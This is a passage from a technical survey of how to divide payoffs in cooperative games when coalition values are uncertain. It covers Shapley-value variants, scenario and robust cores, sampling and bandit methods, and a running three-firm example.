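Balkanski and colleagues also proposed a different value that a file can always estimate. If P(S) is the probability that coalition S appears, player i receives

the sum of P(S)v(S)/|S| over all coalitions S that include i.

In other words, each recorded team splits its earnings equally, and each player receives its average over all the records, counting zero for teams it wasn't in. They call this the data-dependent Shapley value and prove that it is the only rule with four properties:

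- The payments add up to the average value of a recorded coalition.
- Two players who always appear together receive the same.
- A player who never appears receives nothing.
- If the records are a mixture of two sources, the payments are the same mixture of the payments for each source.

The proof starts with a source that produces only one coalition. Its members always appear together and nobody else appears, so the first three properties imply an equal split among them. Every other source is a mixture of such sources, so the last property determines how its rewards are split.

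If all seven coalitions of the three firms are equally likely, A receives (0 + 30 + 25 + 40)/7 = 95/7, or about 13.6. B receives 90/7 and C 85/7. The payments add up to 270/7, about 38.6, because the rule divides the average earnings of a recorded coalition, but the firms have 120 to share. Scaling the payments up to that total gives about (42.2, 40, 37.8), which is closer to an equal split than the Shapley value is.

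The rule suits a phone that attributes battery use to its apps, because the task there is to divide the recorded total. It suits the department head less well, because it never compares a team with and without a given person. Someone who added nothing but sat on many successful teams would receive an equal share of what each team earned, whereas the original Shapley value would give them nothing.

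The Shapley value also uses equal splits, but of the surplus that each group adds beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. The two pairs that include A have surpluses of 60 and 50, and the other pair has a surplus of 40. The surplus of all three firms is 120 − 150 = −30. A receives half of each of its pairs' surpluses and a third of the three-firm surplus, which is 30 + 25 − 10 = 45.

### How much a payment varies

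*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for random coalition values, which make the surpluses and payments random too. The variance of a player's payment is the sum, over every pair of coalitions that include the player, of the covariance of their surpluses divided by the product of their sizes.

The covariances can matter more than the size of the swings. With independent swings of 40, A's Shapley value has a standard deviation of 16.3. If a single shock e instead raises the values of all three pairs, the surpluses of AB and AC rise by e and that of the three firms falls by 3e, so A's payment changes by e/2 + e/2 − e = 0. The same holds for B and C, so the payments stay at (45, 40, 35) for any e, though a large enough shock would still give the pairs a reason to leave.

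The Shapley value is a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of players. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this sum for one kind of Gaussian process, a model that predicts each quantity with a normal distribution instead of a single number. In their kind, the prediction is a sum of separate terms, one for each set of inputs. With the inputs as players, a computer can find the exact mean and variance of the payments in time that grows with the square of the number of inputs. The variance comes from limited training data, so more data would usually reduce it.

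Jia and Pei study variation that more data doesn't remove. In one example, hospitals sell access to patient records for training a prediction model. Each query returns a random 500 records per hospital, so the hospitals' Shapley values change between queries. Averaging a hospital's Shapley value over m independent queries divides its variance by m. For the three firms, ten years of records would give an estimate of A's average Shapley value with an error of about 5.2.

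That figure assumes an exact Shapley value for each year. Jia and Pei point out that estimating it from a few joining orders adds sampling error to the measured variance. With one random order per year, the standard deviation for A would be about 47 instead of 16.3, which could make A's contribution look far less reliable than it is.

Their simplest method requests fresh data for every repetition. A second draws a pool from each source once and resamples from it, and a third does the same but resamples more for the players whose contributions vary most. They tested the methods on an artificial regression task with ten players, on wine-quality and digit data, and in games with up to 1,000 players. Pooling gave steadier estimates when access to the sources was limited, but it required more local computing. An unrepresentative pool would also distort every estimate that draws on it.

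### Letting earlier results guide the next valuation

The sampling methods described so far all choose coalitions without using the results as they come in. *ShaplEIG* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to the valuations already made and picks the coalition to value next that it expects will most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The process assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns how much each player's presence matters. Refitting it after every valuation is slow, and one run with 2,048 valuations could take 23 hours.

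Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, made this 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. The formula for φ_A at the start of this section uses only differences between the value of a coalition and the value of everyone outside it, so they value each coalition together with its complement and model just the difference. This halves the data the model has to handle. They also refit the model only when the number of valuations reaches a power of two.

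Rundel and colleagues compared this method with six others on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, 30 times each. Over the 14 games that allowed the full range of budgets, from 256 to 8,192 valuations, it had the lowest average error at every budget. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for the next best method, which sometimes needed about twice as many valuations to reach the same accuracy. Other methods did better on a few small games, and the researchers don't know why.

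The extra computing saves time overall when a valuation takes a tenth of a second or more. At a hundredth of a second, the simpler methods reach the same accuracy sooner. Valuations for dividing credit among web pages take well over a tenth of a second, because each needs two calls to a language model. But those valuations are noisy and often jump between 0 and 1, so a model that assumes similar coalitions have similar values may fit them less well.

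### Players who can leave and parts with one owner

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a glove market to illustrate the choice between the core and the Shapley value. Two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and a matching pair is worth 1. The core contains only the division that gives everything to the owner of the right glove. The Shapley value gives that owner ⅔ and the other two ⅙ each.

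If the gloves have different owners, the Shapley value is unstable, because the owner of the right glove and one of the others together receive ⅚ but could earn 1 by leaving. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the core as a requirement for independent owners, but only as a diagnostic when one party owns all the parts. For example, software agents trained as a team by one company can't leave. The company needs a credit for each agent that always exists and changes smoothly as the estimates change, and the Shapley value has both properties.

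Core credits could also mislead a single owner by making both left gloves look worthless, even though the right glove earns nothing without one. But Shapley credits can reward a part that harms the complete system and helps only smaller ones, like the marker in the cat pictures. To decide whether to remove a part, an owner should measure the system's value without it.

The department head's case is in between, because the department has one owner but the staff can resign. She could start with the Shapley value and change it as little as possible to satisfy the groups that might really leave. For example, when the three firms earn only 80, the Shapley value is about (31.7, 26.7, 21.7), which leaves A and B 1.7 short of the 60 they could earn together without C. Taking 1.7 from C and splitting it equally between A and B gives (32.5, 27.5, 20), which no coalition blocks.

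Noisy values make it harder to know whether such a correction is needed. If the estimate of each pair's value has an independent error of 10, each firm's Shapley payment is typically off by about 4, but the estimated slack of AB is off by about 7, so a shortfall of 1.7 could easily be noise. Most of the error in the slack comes from the estimated value of AB, which affects both the payments and the amount the pair could earn by leaving. Averaging ten measurements of AB's value would reduce the error in its slack to about 3.2, still almost twice the shortfall.

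## Setting payments when every coalition's value is observed repeatedly

With full-information feedback, the firms see what every pair would have earned in each round, but they still don't know how likely each value is. Suppose all three always earn 120 together, each earns nothing alone, and they have seen 99 rounds of values for the pairs. These values vary less than in the earlier examples. The highest value seen for each pair, its peak, is 84 for AB, 76 for AC and 63 for BC.

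### Divisions that survive every round

In *Probabilistically robust stabilizing allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping only the efficient divisions that no coalition would have blocked in any observed round, a set they call the scenario core. Each coalition must receive at least its peak observed value, so C can have at most 36, B at most 44 and A at most 57. The remaining divisions form a triangle with corners (57, 44, 19), (57, 27, 36) and (40, 44, 36).

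The robust core always lies inside the scenario core, because a coalition's highest observed value can't exceed its highest possible value, which the firms don't know.

The department head also fitted payments to a sample, but each of her records covered one past team, and her guarantee was about future teams. Here each record covers a whole round and includes every coalition's value, and the guarantee is about future rounds.

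### The chance that the next round upsets the division

The firms need a rule for choosing one division from the triangle. Choosing the division with the smallest sum of squares gives (42, 42, 36). How likely is some pair to block this division in the next round?

Suppose the firms had all 100 rounds, the 99 they have seen and the next one. Fixing the total leaves two free payments, so conditions from at most two rounds determine the best division. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) gives the general limit of one round per free variable. The next round can upset the division only if it is one of those two. If the rounds are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the next one, so the chance that the next round upsets the division is at most 2 in 100.

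That figure is an average over all the records the firms might have had, and an unlucky record can give a worse division. The standard scenario theorem, which *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) applies to control problems, limits this risk. With K rounds and two free payments, the probability that the chosen division's chance of failure exceeds f is at most

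(1 − f)ᴷ + Kf(1 − f)ᴷ⁻¹,

which is the probability that an event with chance f happens at most once in K rounds. For 99 rounds, this expression falls to 1% at f = 6.5%. The firms can therefore be 99% confident that the next round has at most a 6.5% chance of upsetting the division.

Pantazis and colleagues proved something broader, a bound on the chance that the next round upsets any division in the scenario core. The firms could then choose a division by any method, or bargain over it, after seeing the data. The bound depends on s, the number of rounds that determine the scenario core. For the three firms, s is 3 if the peaks came from different rounds. With probability at least 1 − β, the chance is at most

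1 − [β / (K × C(K, s))]^(1/(K − s)),

where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s rounds from K. With β = 1%, this gives 20%. Their alternative bound, which the firms can calculate before collecting any data, replaces s with the number of smaller coalitions and drops the K that multiplies C(K, s). It gives 16% if the firms count only the three pairs. If all six smaller coalitions had uncertain values, the two bounds would be 28% and 24%.

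The standard theorem gives a tighter bound for the whole scenario core. Each pair's peak is the smallest number at least as large as every observed value of that pair, so the three peaks together solve a sampled program with three variables. For three variables, the theorem gives a bound of 8.2%.

| What the bound covers | Method | Chance of failure after 99 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One division chosen by a fixed rule, averaged over possible records | At most two rounds in 100 matter | 2% |
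| One division chosen by a fixed rule, with 99% confidence | Standard theorem, two variables | 6.5% |
| The whole scenario core, averaged over possible records | Each of three pairs has a 1 in 100 chance of a new peak | 3% |
| The whole scenario core, with 99% confidence | Standard theorem, three variables | 8.2% |
| The whole scenario core, with 99% confidence | Pantazis and colleagues, before seeing the data | 16% |
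| The whole scenario core, with 99% confidence | Pantazis and colleagues, after seeing the data | 20% |

None of these bounds assumes anything about the shape of the distribution, but they all require the total to be certain, the rounds to be independent, and future rounds to follow the same distribution as past ones. Ninety-nine consecutive hours of wind would give much less protection than 99 hours from different weeks. All the bounds except the 3% and 8.2% figures also assume that some division survives whatever rounds the firms draw.

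Pantazis and colleagues tested their bound on a game with four players who earn 17.3 together. The values of the other coalitions varied uniformly within 0.5 of their averages. Only the four three-player coalitions affected the scenario core, so s was never more than 4. With β at 0.01%, the formula above gives a bound of about 15% after 200 rounds and 2.2% after 2,000. The failure rate in a million test rounds was always below the bound. This is unsurprising, since the chance that any of the four coalitions exceeds its highest observed value in a new round averages at most 2% after 200 rounds and 0.2% after 2,000.

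### When each player has its own data

Firms may not want to share their records. In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) let each player draw its own private rounds. For a division to be stable, each coalition must receive at least the highest value that any of its members has seen for it. Two players can disagree about whether a division is stable because they have seen different rounds.

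Their guarantee treats the players separately. For each player, they bound the chance that a new round upsets a coalition containing that player, then add these chances together. The risks of an unrepresentative sample also add up. (The printed formula for a single division counts from one event instead of zero, which would give almost complete confidence in a failure chance of almost nothing. The figures here use the standard count.)

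If each of the three firms had 33 of the 99 rounds, the bound for each firm would be about 21.6% at 99% overall confidence. The three bounds would sum to 65%, ten times the 6.5% for shared data. Even if each firm had 99 private rounds, the sum would be 23%, while pooling all 297 rounds would give 2.2%.

The firms lose much less by keeping their data private than these bounds suggest. Under the private rule, AB's payment has to cover AB's highest value across A's 33 rounds and B's 33 rounds. A new round beats all 66 earlier ones with probability at most 1/67, so the chance that any of the three pairs sets a new high averages at most 4.5%, compared with 3% for shared data. The bounds are loose because the proof counts a departure by AB twice, once for A and once for B, and ignores the protection each firm gets from the other's records.

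### When no division survives

The scenario core can only shrink as data accumulate. If the robust core is empty, the scenario core will usually become empty too after enough rounds. With the earlier swings of 40, this happens once every pair has had at least one good year, which has a 91% chance of occurring within five rounds.

This can happen even when a stable division exists in every round. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) studies a network operator and the owners of computers that run its tasks. It proves that the game has a non-empty core in every possible outcome and calls this robust core non-emptiness. But a different division may be stable in each outcome, as in Habis and Herings's example, where the player who can earn 1 alone changes with the state.

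With normal noise, the scenario core always becomes empty eventually. Pantazis and colleagues found this in their four-player game when they replaced uniform noise with nearly normal noise of standard deviation 0.3. Payments to the four groups of three can total at most 3.4 more than the sum of the groups' average values. On average, the sum of their highest observed values exceeds that limit after about 260 rounds.

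They then allowed a shortfall in each round and chose the payments that minimize the total shortfall. After solving the program, they counted the rounds in which some coalition's value is at least its payment. This count gives lower and upper bounds on the chance of failure, provided that the solution is unique and no exact amount recurs among the values.

This method can choose divisions that fail often by small amounts. With the swings of 40 and a long record, it would choose (50, 40, 30). Some pair would block that division in 7 rounds out of 8, but the largest shortfall would average only 8.75. The division (70, 30, 20) fails in only half of all rounds, but its average shortfall is 15. The firms would see from the count that their division fails often, but they would have to look for the alternative themselves.

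The firms could also use fewer rounds. If the pairs' values had normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, the peaks would reach the limit after about 450 rounds on average, but 99 rounds would usually leave some divisions. The average chance that the next round upsets any of them would be at most 3%. The firms can then choose how much risk to accept by choosing the number of rounds, as long as they do so without looking at the values.

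### A safety margin for the averages

Firms that care only about average earnings can use the expected core, but they have to estimate the averages. If they pay a pair exactly its average over 99 rounds, the payment could easily be a little below the pair's true average. The 2023 paper on the expected core by Pantazis and colleagues addresses this by requiring payments that give each coalition at least its average value under every distribution close to the observed one.

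The distributionally robust core uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how close two distributions are. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With 99 observed values, raising all of them by 1 moves the distribution a distance of 1, and so does raising a single one by 99. The nearby distributions therefore include some with rare, very high values that nobody has seen. A division is in the distributionally robust core if it is efficient and pays every coalition at least its highest average value across all distributions within a chosen radius r of the observed one.

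For a pair whose value can rise without limit, this highest average is the observed average plus r. If the observed averages were 60, 50 and 40, the pairs would need 60 + r, 50 + r and 40 + r. The firms can pay these amounts as long as r is at most 30, the largest slack they can give every pair.

Pantazis and colleagues set the radius from the number of rounds K and the accepted risk β:

r = [log(c/β) / (qK)]^(1/max(m, 2)),

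where m is the number of uncertain quantities, such as wind speeds at different sites. The formula applies when K is large enough to make r at most 1, and the theorem excludes m = 2. The true distribution must have light tails, so that extreme values become rare faster than exponentially. Normal distributions and all bounded ones qualify. The constants c and q depend on these tails and on m, and the firms would rarely know them. With one uncertain quantity, halving the radius takes four times as many rounds, but with ten it takes 1,024 times as many.

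If each coalition has its own independent data, every division in the distributionally robust core is also in the true expected core with probability at least the product of (1 − β) over all coalitions. The paper applies the same product when all coalitions share one data set and one radius, but this bound is needlessly weak. With shared data there is only one set of nearby distributions, and if it contains the true distribution, the guarantee holds for every coalition at once, so the confidence is 1 − β. With 20 players and β = 1%, this is 99%, while the product over about a million coalitions is practically zero. If players pool their private data within each coalition, the data sets overlap, and the confidence is 1 minus the sum of the coalitions' β values.

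As data accumulate, the distributionally robust core converges to the expected core with probability 1. This requires a radius that shrinks to zero, accepted risks that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and coalition values that change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the uncertain quantities. This result also assumes that the distributionally robust core is never empty. That assumption fails in the game where a single player earns 1, a pair earns 2 and all three players earn 3, because any safety margin for the pairs rules out the only stable division.

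A three-player simulation added the same random amount between 0 and 1 to the value of every coalition smaller than the full group. With a radius of 0.3, the estimates were high enough in all 500 repetitions with at least 10 rounds. With a radius of 0.03, a few estimates were too low even after 500 rounds. Ordinary sampling error explains both results. The random amount has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an average over 500 rounds has a typical error of 0.013, less than half the smaller radius.

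The firms can set a margin without unknown constants if they know the range of each pair's value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. For 99 rounds with swings of 40 in either direction, it gives a margin of 13.6 at 99% confidence across the three pairs. Adding this margin to observed averages of 60, 50 and 40 means the pairs would need 73.6, 63.6 and 53.6. The Shapley value gives them 85, 80 and 75, so the firms can be confident that (45, 40, 35) is stable on average, even if the same 99 rounds leave the scenario core empty.

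### Reaching a division without an organiser

Many divisions may pass the chosen test, and players may not trust an organiser to pick one. *Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (Raja and Grammatico, 2020) presents two procedures that let players reach a division in the robust core by exchanging proposals.

In the bargaining procedure, each player proposes a complete division and averages it with the proposals of the players it can currently communicate with. It then moves to the nearest division that gives every coalition it belongs to at least that coalition's value in that round. The three firms might start by each claiming all 120. If everyone can communicate, the average is (40, 40, 40). Suppose the pairs' values in that round are 84, 76 and 63. A and B together receive only 80, less than their value of 84, so both propose (42, 42, 36). C's coalitions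 all receive enough, so C keeps (40, 40, 40). The new average gives C 37.3. If the same values keep coming up, the next average gives C 36.4, and later ones get closer to (42, 42, 36).

The procedure works because the robust core lies inside every player's acceptable set in every round. Averaging the proposals or moving them to the nearest acceptable division never takes them, as a whole, further from any division in the robust core. To prove that the proposals converge to a single division, Raja and Grammatico assume that the robust core is non-empty, that only finitely many sets of values can occur, and that each set recurs within some fixed number of rounds. They also assume that the communication links connect all the players over each such period.

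The other procedure, which they call payoff allocation, moves each averaged proposal towards the core of the current round's game, or through it and out the other side. It needs every coalition's value, while in the bargaining procedure each player needs only the values of the coalitions it belongs to, about half of the total. In both procedures, the number of values needed grows exponentially with the number of players. In payoff allocation, a player may have to propose a division that it wouldn't accept, so Raja and Grammatico suggest that a central authority might have to reward players for taking part.

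In a three-firm example with a total of 8 to divide, the payoff allocation process ended at (2.4, 3, 2.6) and the bargaining process ended at about (2.33, 2.83, 2.83). Both divisions are stable, but the firms' payments depended on the procedure.

The larger test involved six prosumers, households that both produce and consume electricity. Each had a 7 kWh battery that started half full, could charge or discharge at up to 3.5 kW, and lost 5% of the energy each way. A coalition's value was the money its members would save over six hours by running their batteries together instead of separately. The full group sold its expected surplus in advance, so its total saving was certain, but uncertain renewable output made the smaller coalitions' savings uncertain. In each of 100 runs, every household began by claiming the whole saving. The proposals approached the robust core under both procedures.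 Payoff allocation was fastest when players moved through the current core and gave the new proposal a weight of 4/5. The test measured how fast the procedures work when a stable division exists, but not how often real households would have one.

### A joint investment with uncertain revenue

Some groups have to spend money before they see any coalition's value. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) studies a network owner and several service providers that might jointly pay for computers at the edge of a telephone network. Only the service providers earn revenue from users, but they can't install anything without the network owner. The partners choose the capacity that maximises their expected profit over five years, then use the nucleolus to divide the actual profit at the end.

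Sakr and colleagues estimated how likely the partnership is to be stable, using Doan and Nguyen's result that a game stays stable if no player's contribution strays too far from its average. They bounded the chance that each provider's revenue stays within this limit, then multiplied these chances together, assuming that providers' revenues are independent. For the three firms, the limit is about 21.2. If each firm's contribution had a standard deviation of 5, the partnership would be stable with a probability of at least 84%, and with a standard deviation of 10, at least 47%. These bounds are cautious, since with normally distributed contributions and a standard deviation of 10, the probability would be at least 90%.

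The guarantee is much stronger when revenue varies independently from hour to hour, because good and bad hours cancel out. Even if a provider's revenue in each hour could be anything from zero to twice its average, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most 0.03% that the total over five years (43,800 hours) differs from its expected value by 2% or more. This helps explain why Sakr and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of stability reached 1 for providers of similar size, even with high uncertainty.

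Real traffic is less convenient, since a popular video can raise demand for months. When they simulated such lasting swings, the bound on stability could fall so low that it was useless. They therefore also bounded the probability that total revenue exceeds the cost, which is at least

1 / (1 + Var(U)/(E[U] − cost)²),

where U is total revenue. With an expected profit of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, this is 80%. The bound stayed high in cases where the stability bound was useless. But it concerns only the total, so every partner comes out ahead only if the division never gives anyone a loss when the group makes a profit.

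Stability is also a weak requirement in this game. No coalition earns anything without the network owner, so giving the owner all the profit is stable whenever the full group earns at least as much as every smaller one. A high probability of stability therefore means that a stable division probably exists, but the service providers might never accept it. The simulations used current computing prices but made-up traffic, so they can't show how likely a real partnership is to be stable.

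### Values that come from a model

All these methods require the value of every smaller coalition in every round, but Raja and Grammatico point out that these coalitions never form. In their battery example, a computer calculates what each group would have saved. Pantazis and colleagues also allow the data to come from a prediction model.

More rounds reduce the error from chance, but they don't correct a model that is wrong in the same way each time. Suppose the firms' model always puts AB's value 10 too low, perhaps because it leaves out a customer that A and B could serve together. The division (42, 42, 36) pays the pair 84, which matches its highest calculated value, but AB would actually block the division whenever its calculated value was above 74. The firms couldn't detect this error from the 99 rounds, or even from 10,000. To find it, A and B would have to work as a pair for a while,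 and during that time the firms would see only that pair's value.

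## Choosing which coalitions to test

If each trial takes three months, trying every coalition except the full group once would take 18 months for three firms and more than 260,000 years for 20. The firms therefore have to decide which coalitions to try, how often, and when they know enough to set the payments.

Tran and colleagues study this problem with bandit feedback and independent rounds. The organiser wants a division in the expected core and already knows the average total. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in the three-firm example one unit stands for 120. The rewards for pairs of firms again swing by 40 in either direction.

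### When no number of tests is enough

Suppose two players always earn 1 together. Player 1 alone earns 1 with probability a and otherwise nothing, and player 2 alone earns 1 with probability 1 − a. Player 1 must receive at least a and player 2 at least 1 − a, which uses up the whole reward, so the core contains only the division (a, 1 − a). An organiser who doesn't know a must find this division exactly. After 10,000 tests of player 1, her estimate of a is typically off by about 0.005. If she divides the reward using an estimate that is too low, player 1 gains by leaving, and if it is too high, player 2 does. More tests make the error smaller but almost never remove it.

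Tran and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the core has less than full dimension (n − 1 for n players). In such games, no method with a finite number of tests can guarantee more than an 80% chance of returning a core division. The three firms' hexagon has full dimension, but a line segment or a point would not.

Their proof uses two games with nearly equal coalition values and cores that don't overlap. They start from a strictly convex game and lower one coalition's average by a tiny amount ε. From each of these two games, the original and the altered one, they build a new game whose core is a single face of the old core. The two faces are parallel, with a gap between them. For any number of tests, ε can be so small that the results look almost the same in both new games. In the two-player case, it is hard to tell from a million tests whether a is 0.5 or 0.50015. By the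 inequality in the proof, a method that returns the division in the core at least 80% of the time when a is 0.5 would return that same division at least 44% of the time when a is 0.50015, even though it is no longer in the core.

*Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) gives the general condition for answering a question with a finite number of noisy experiments. At least one correct answer must stay correct when the true averages change by a tiny amount. No correct answer does so in the two-player game. If the organiser knew that *a* was a whole number of hundredths, a finite number of tests would be enough, because the nearest other possible value would be 0.01 away.

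Some room in the core has the same effect. Suppose the average values the two players earn alone add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The organiser can pay each player its estimated average plus half of what is left, and this division is stable if neither estimate is off by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 880 tests of each player are enough for 95% confidence. If the room shrinks by half, she needs four times as many tests. A core can therefore have full dimension and still be too thin to find in practice, as Tran and colleagues point out.

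The assumption that the organiser knows the average total matters for the same reason. Payments must add up to it exactly, and she can't learn an average exactly from a finite number of tests. If she doesn't know the total, she could fix every payment but one and give the last player whatever remains.

### Averaging several corners of the core

With exact values, one marginal vector of a convex game, such as (0, 60, 60) for the order ABC, would be a stable division. With noisy values, this corner of the core is a poor target, since a slight underestimate of B's payment makes A and B want to leave. A point in the middle of the core is safer. Any average of corners is in the core, so Tran and colleagues estimate several corners and average them. Their Common-Points-Picking algorithm works as follows:

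1. Choose n joining orders.
2. For each order, test the nested coalitions once: the first player, then the first two, and so on up to all n. One pass through all the orders takes n² tests.
3. After K passes, estimate each order's marginal vector from the average results.
4. Put a box around each estimate that probably contains the true corner. Every payment in the box is within b = √(2 log(nK/δ)/K) of its estimate, where δ sets the risk.
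5. Stop if the boxes are small enough compared with the shape that the estimated corners form. Otherwise, make another pass.
6. Pay the average of the n estimated marginal vectors.

For three firms, the estimated corners form a triangle on the drawing of all ways to divide 120. The true corners for the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are (0, 60, 60), (80, 0, 40) and (50, 70, 0). The organiser knows only that each true corner lies in its box, so many slightly different triangles are possible, and she needs a point inside all of them.

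To find a point in the core, the algorithm shifts each side of the estimated triangle inward by the diagonal of a box. The boxes at the two ends of that side are then entirely on the outer side of the shifted line. If the third corner's box is on the inner side, the line separates it from the other two. Three such lines can enclose a small triangle, and every point in it belongs to all the possible triangles and is therefore in the core.

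The centre of a triangle is a third of the way from each side to the opposite corner, so it is inside the three lines if the triangle's heights are more than three times the diagonal. With n players the fraction is 1/n, and the algorithm stops when every box is at least n diagonals beyond the shifted face opposite it. For the three firms, the average would then be close to (43.3, 43.3, 33.3), giving every pair a slack of at least 26.7.

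Two orders are not enough for three players. The organiser would know only that the line segment between two true corners lies in the core. If both corners were slightly to the same side of the estimated segment, the true segment would not touch it. No point therefore belongs to every possible segment. The same argument applies to fewer than n orders in any game with n players, because the corners then fit in a flat surface that can shift sideways.

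### The choice of orders

The algorithm accepts any n orders, but some choices require far more tests than others. Tran and colleagues first propose taking one order and the n − 1 orders made by swapping two neighbouring players in it. Starting from ABC, this adds BAC and ACB, giving the corners (0, 60, 60), (60, 0, 60) and (0, 70, 50). They form a thin triangle whose smallest height is 11.2, compared with 64.5 for ABC, BCA and CAB.

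With the three firms' true corners in the stopping rule, the algorithm would reach 95% confidence in all the boxes at once after about 27,000 passes with ABC, BCA and CAB, or 245,000 tests. With ABC and its neighbours, it would need about 10 million tests and would allocate close to (20, 43.3, 56.7), which leaves A and B a slack of only 3.3.

Orders like ABC, BCA and CAB, in which the first player moves to the back each time, are called cyclic. They can work even if the game is convex but not strictly convex. Suppose three university departments can share a computing lab that costs 60 to set up. Two departments save 60 by sharing and three save 120, so the first department in any order adds nothing to the savings and each later one adds 60. The cyclic orders give the corners (0, 60, 60), (60, 0, 60) and (60, 60, 0), which form a large triangle. But ABC and ACB both give (0, 60, 60), so the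 corners for ABC and its neighbours form only a line segment, and the algorithm would never stop if it used them.

Tran and colleagues also use a shared computing lab as an example, but they make the game strictly convex by assuming that each extra department lowers the average maintenance cost by more than the one before. When departments share a fixed cost, each extra department lowers the average by less than the one before. An organiser should therefore have a specific reason to believe the game is strictly convex, such as a service that becomes much more useful as its network grows.

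### The bounds on the number of tests

For one order and its neighbours, Tran and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a division in the expected core after a number of tests of order

n¹⁵ log(n/(δς))/ς⁴,

where ς is the margin by which a player adds more to a larger coalition. The three firms' margin is 10 out of 120, or 1/12, so the bound is 3¹⁵ × 12⁴, about 3 × 10¹¹, before the logarithm and the constant. The constants in the proof would multiply it by nearly 90,000 more. The bound is so large because it has to cover the thinnest triangle that any game with this margin can produce.

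For the cyclic orders, the bound is of order

n⁵ c⁴ log(nc/(δς))/ς⁴.

It requires the shape formed by the corners to have a width of at least nς/c, where the width measures how far the shape is from flat. For the three firms, c is about 0.56, and the bound is about 480,000 before the logarithm and the constant. Tran and colleagues could not prove that c stays small in every strictly convex game. They simulated 20,000 games for each of several group sizes from 10 to 1,000 players and found values of c between 0 and 30, with no sign of growth as the number of players increased. But 30⁴ is 810,000, so the bound could still be very large for a game at the upper end of that range.

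Both bounds also grow faster than their powers of n alone, because the margin ς must shrink as the group grows. If each player adds at least ς more for every player already present, the contributions along one order add up to at least ςn(n − 1)/2. That sum can't exceed 1, so ς is at most 2/(n(n − 1)). The bounds therefore grow at least as fast as n²³ and n¹³. Even with c = 1, the second bound is about 4 × 10¹¹ for ten players, leaving out the logarithm and the constant.

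The algorithm doesn't need to know ς or c, since it stops when its boxes are small enough. In simulations with 2 to 10 players, the number of tests grew at nearly the rate of the bound for cyclic orders. Tran and colleagues give the margin in these games as about 0.1/n, but it is closer to 0.2/n² after they scale the rewards to at most 1. In a second set of games, the margin could be arbitrarily small, and the number of tests still grew more slowly than exponentially. This may be because the cyclic corners can be far apart without any margin, as in the lab example. With at most ten players, though, it is hard to tell a high power of n from exponential growth.

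Nobody has proved how many tests a strictly convex game requires. Tran and colleagues tried to adapt the two games from their impossibility proof, but small changes to those games don't always leave them strictly convex. A proof using only two games would also give a lower limit that doesn't depend on n. A limit that grows with n would need many games with similar values and no shared stable division, which Tran and colleagues don't know how to construct.

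### Accepting a small shortfall

An organiser who accepts that some coalitions could gain slightly by leaving needs far fewer tests, even if the core is a single point. The bounds in this part are derived from Hoeffding's inequality and are not published results.

Suppose the organiser of a convex game picks one joining order and tests each of its n nested coalitions m times. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n averages are within η of the truth if m is at least log(2n/δ)/(2η²). Harris and colleagues' bound for estimated marginal vectors then limits any coalition's shortfall to 2nη. To keep every coalition within ε of its value, she can set η = ε/(2n), which takes

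2n³ log(2n/δ)/ε²

tests altogether. For three players with ε and δ both at 0.05, this is about 100,000. In the firms' money, no coalition could then expect to gain more than 6 by leaving.

A more careful count gives a much smaller number of tests. She already knows the average total, so she only needs to test n − 1 coalitions. Each player's payment is the difference between two averages, so if two players next to each other in the order both belong to a coalition, the average between them cancels out of the coalition's total payment. Each average therefore counts at most once, and the coalition's total payment is off by at most (n − 1)η. The number of tests falls to (n − 1)³ log(2(n − 1)/δ)/(2ε²), or about 7,000 for the three firms. It is about 740 for the two players with a and 1 − a, whose core no finite number of tests can find exactly.

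For 20 players, the same formula gives about 9 million tests. An ε of 0.05 is also too large in that case, because the average payment is 0.05. Reducing the possible shortfall to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many tests.

One order is also unfair, since ABC gives A nothing. The organiser can average the payments for an order and its reverse, which for ABC and CBA gives (40, 50, 30). This also gives exact stability if she knows a lower limit on the margin. A marginal vector leaves a coalition no slack only if its members arrive before everyone else, and in a strictly convex game every other coalition has a slack of at least ς. No coalition except N can arrive first both in an order and in its reverse, so the average of the two vectors gives every coalition a slack of at least ς/2. She then needs only enough tests to keep the error below ς/2, which is

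4(n − 1)³ log(4(n − 1)/δ)/ς²,

or about 23,000 for the three firms. This doesn't contradict the need for n orders, because that result assumes that she knows nothing about the margin. The saving depends on the margin being right. If she overestimates it, she may stop too soon, while Common-Points-Picking would carry on testing.

An organiser may instead want to check a division that the players already use. If the game is convex, she can search for the worst-paid coalition, the one with the smallest slack, by minimising a submodular function, as with exact values. *Submodular Function Minimization with Noisy Evaluation Oracle* (Ito, 2019) gives a method that works with noisy values and has an average error of order n^(3/2)/√T after T tests. Ignoring constants, finding a coalition whose slack is within ε of the smallest therefore takes about n³/ε² tests, which is the same growth as for setting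 payments from one order. Ito also proved that, in the worst case, any method has an error of at least order n/√T and so needs at least about n²/ε² tests.

### Small groups

The three firms have only six smaller coalitions, and the cyclic orders already test all of them. The organiser could therefore ignore convexity, test each coalition equally often, and compute the least core from the averages. The resulting division is stable if no average is off by more than half of the best possible slack, which is 30 for the firms. About 176 tests of each coalition, or 1,056 in total, are enough for 95% confidence.

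| Method | What the organiser must know | Guarantee | Tests for three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
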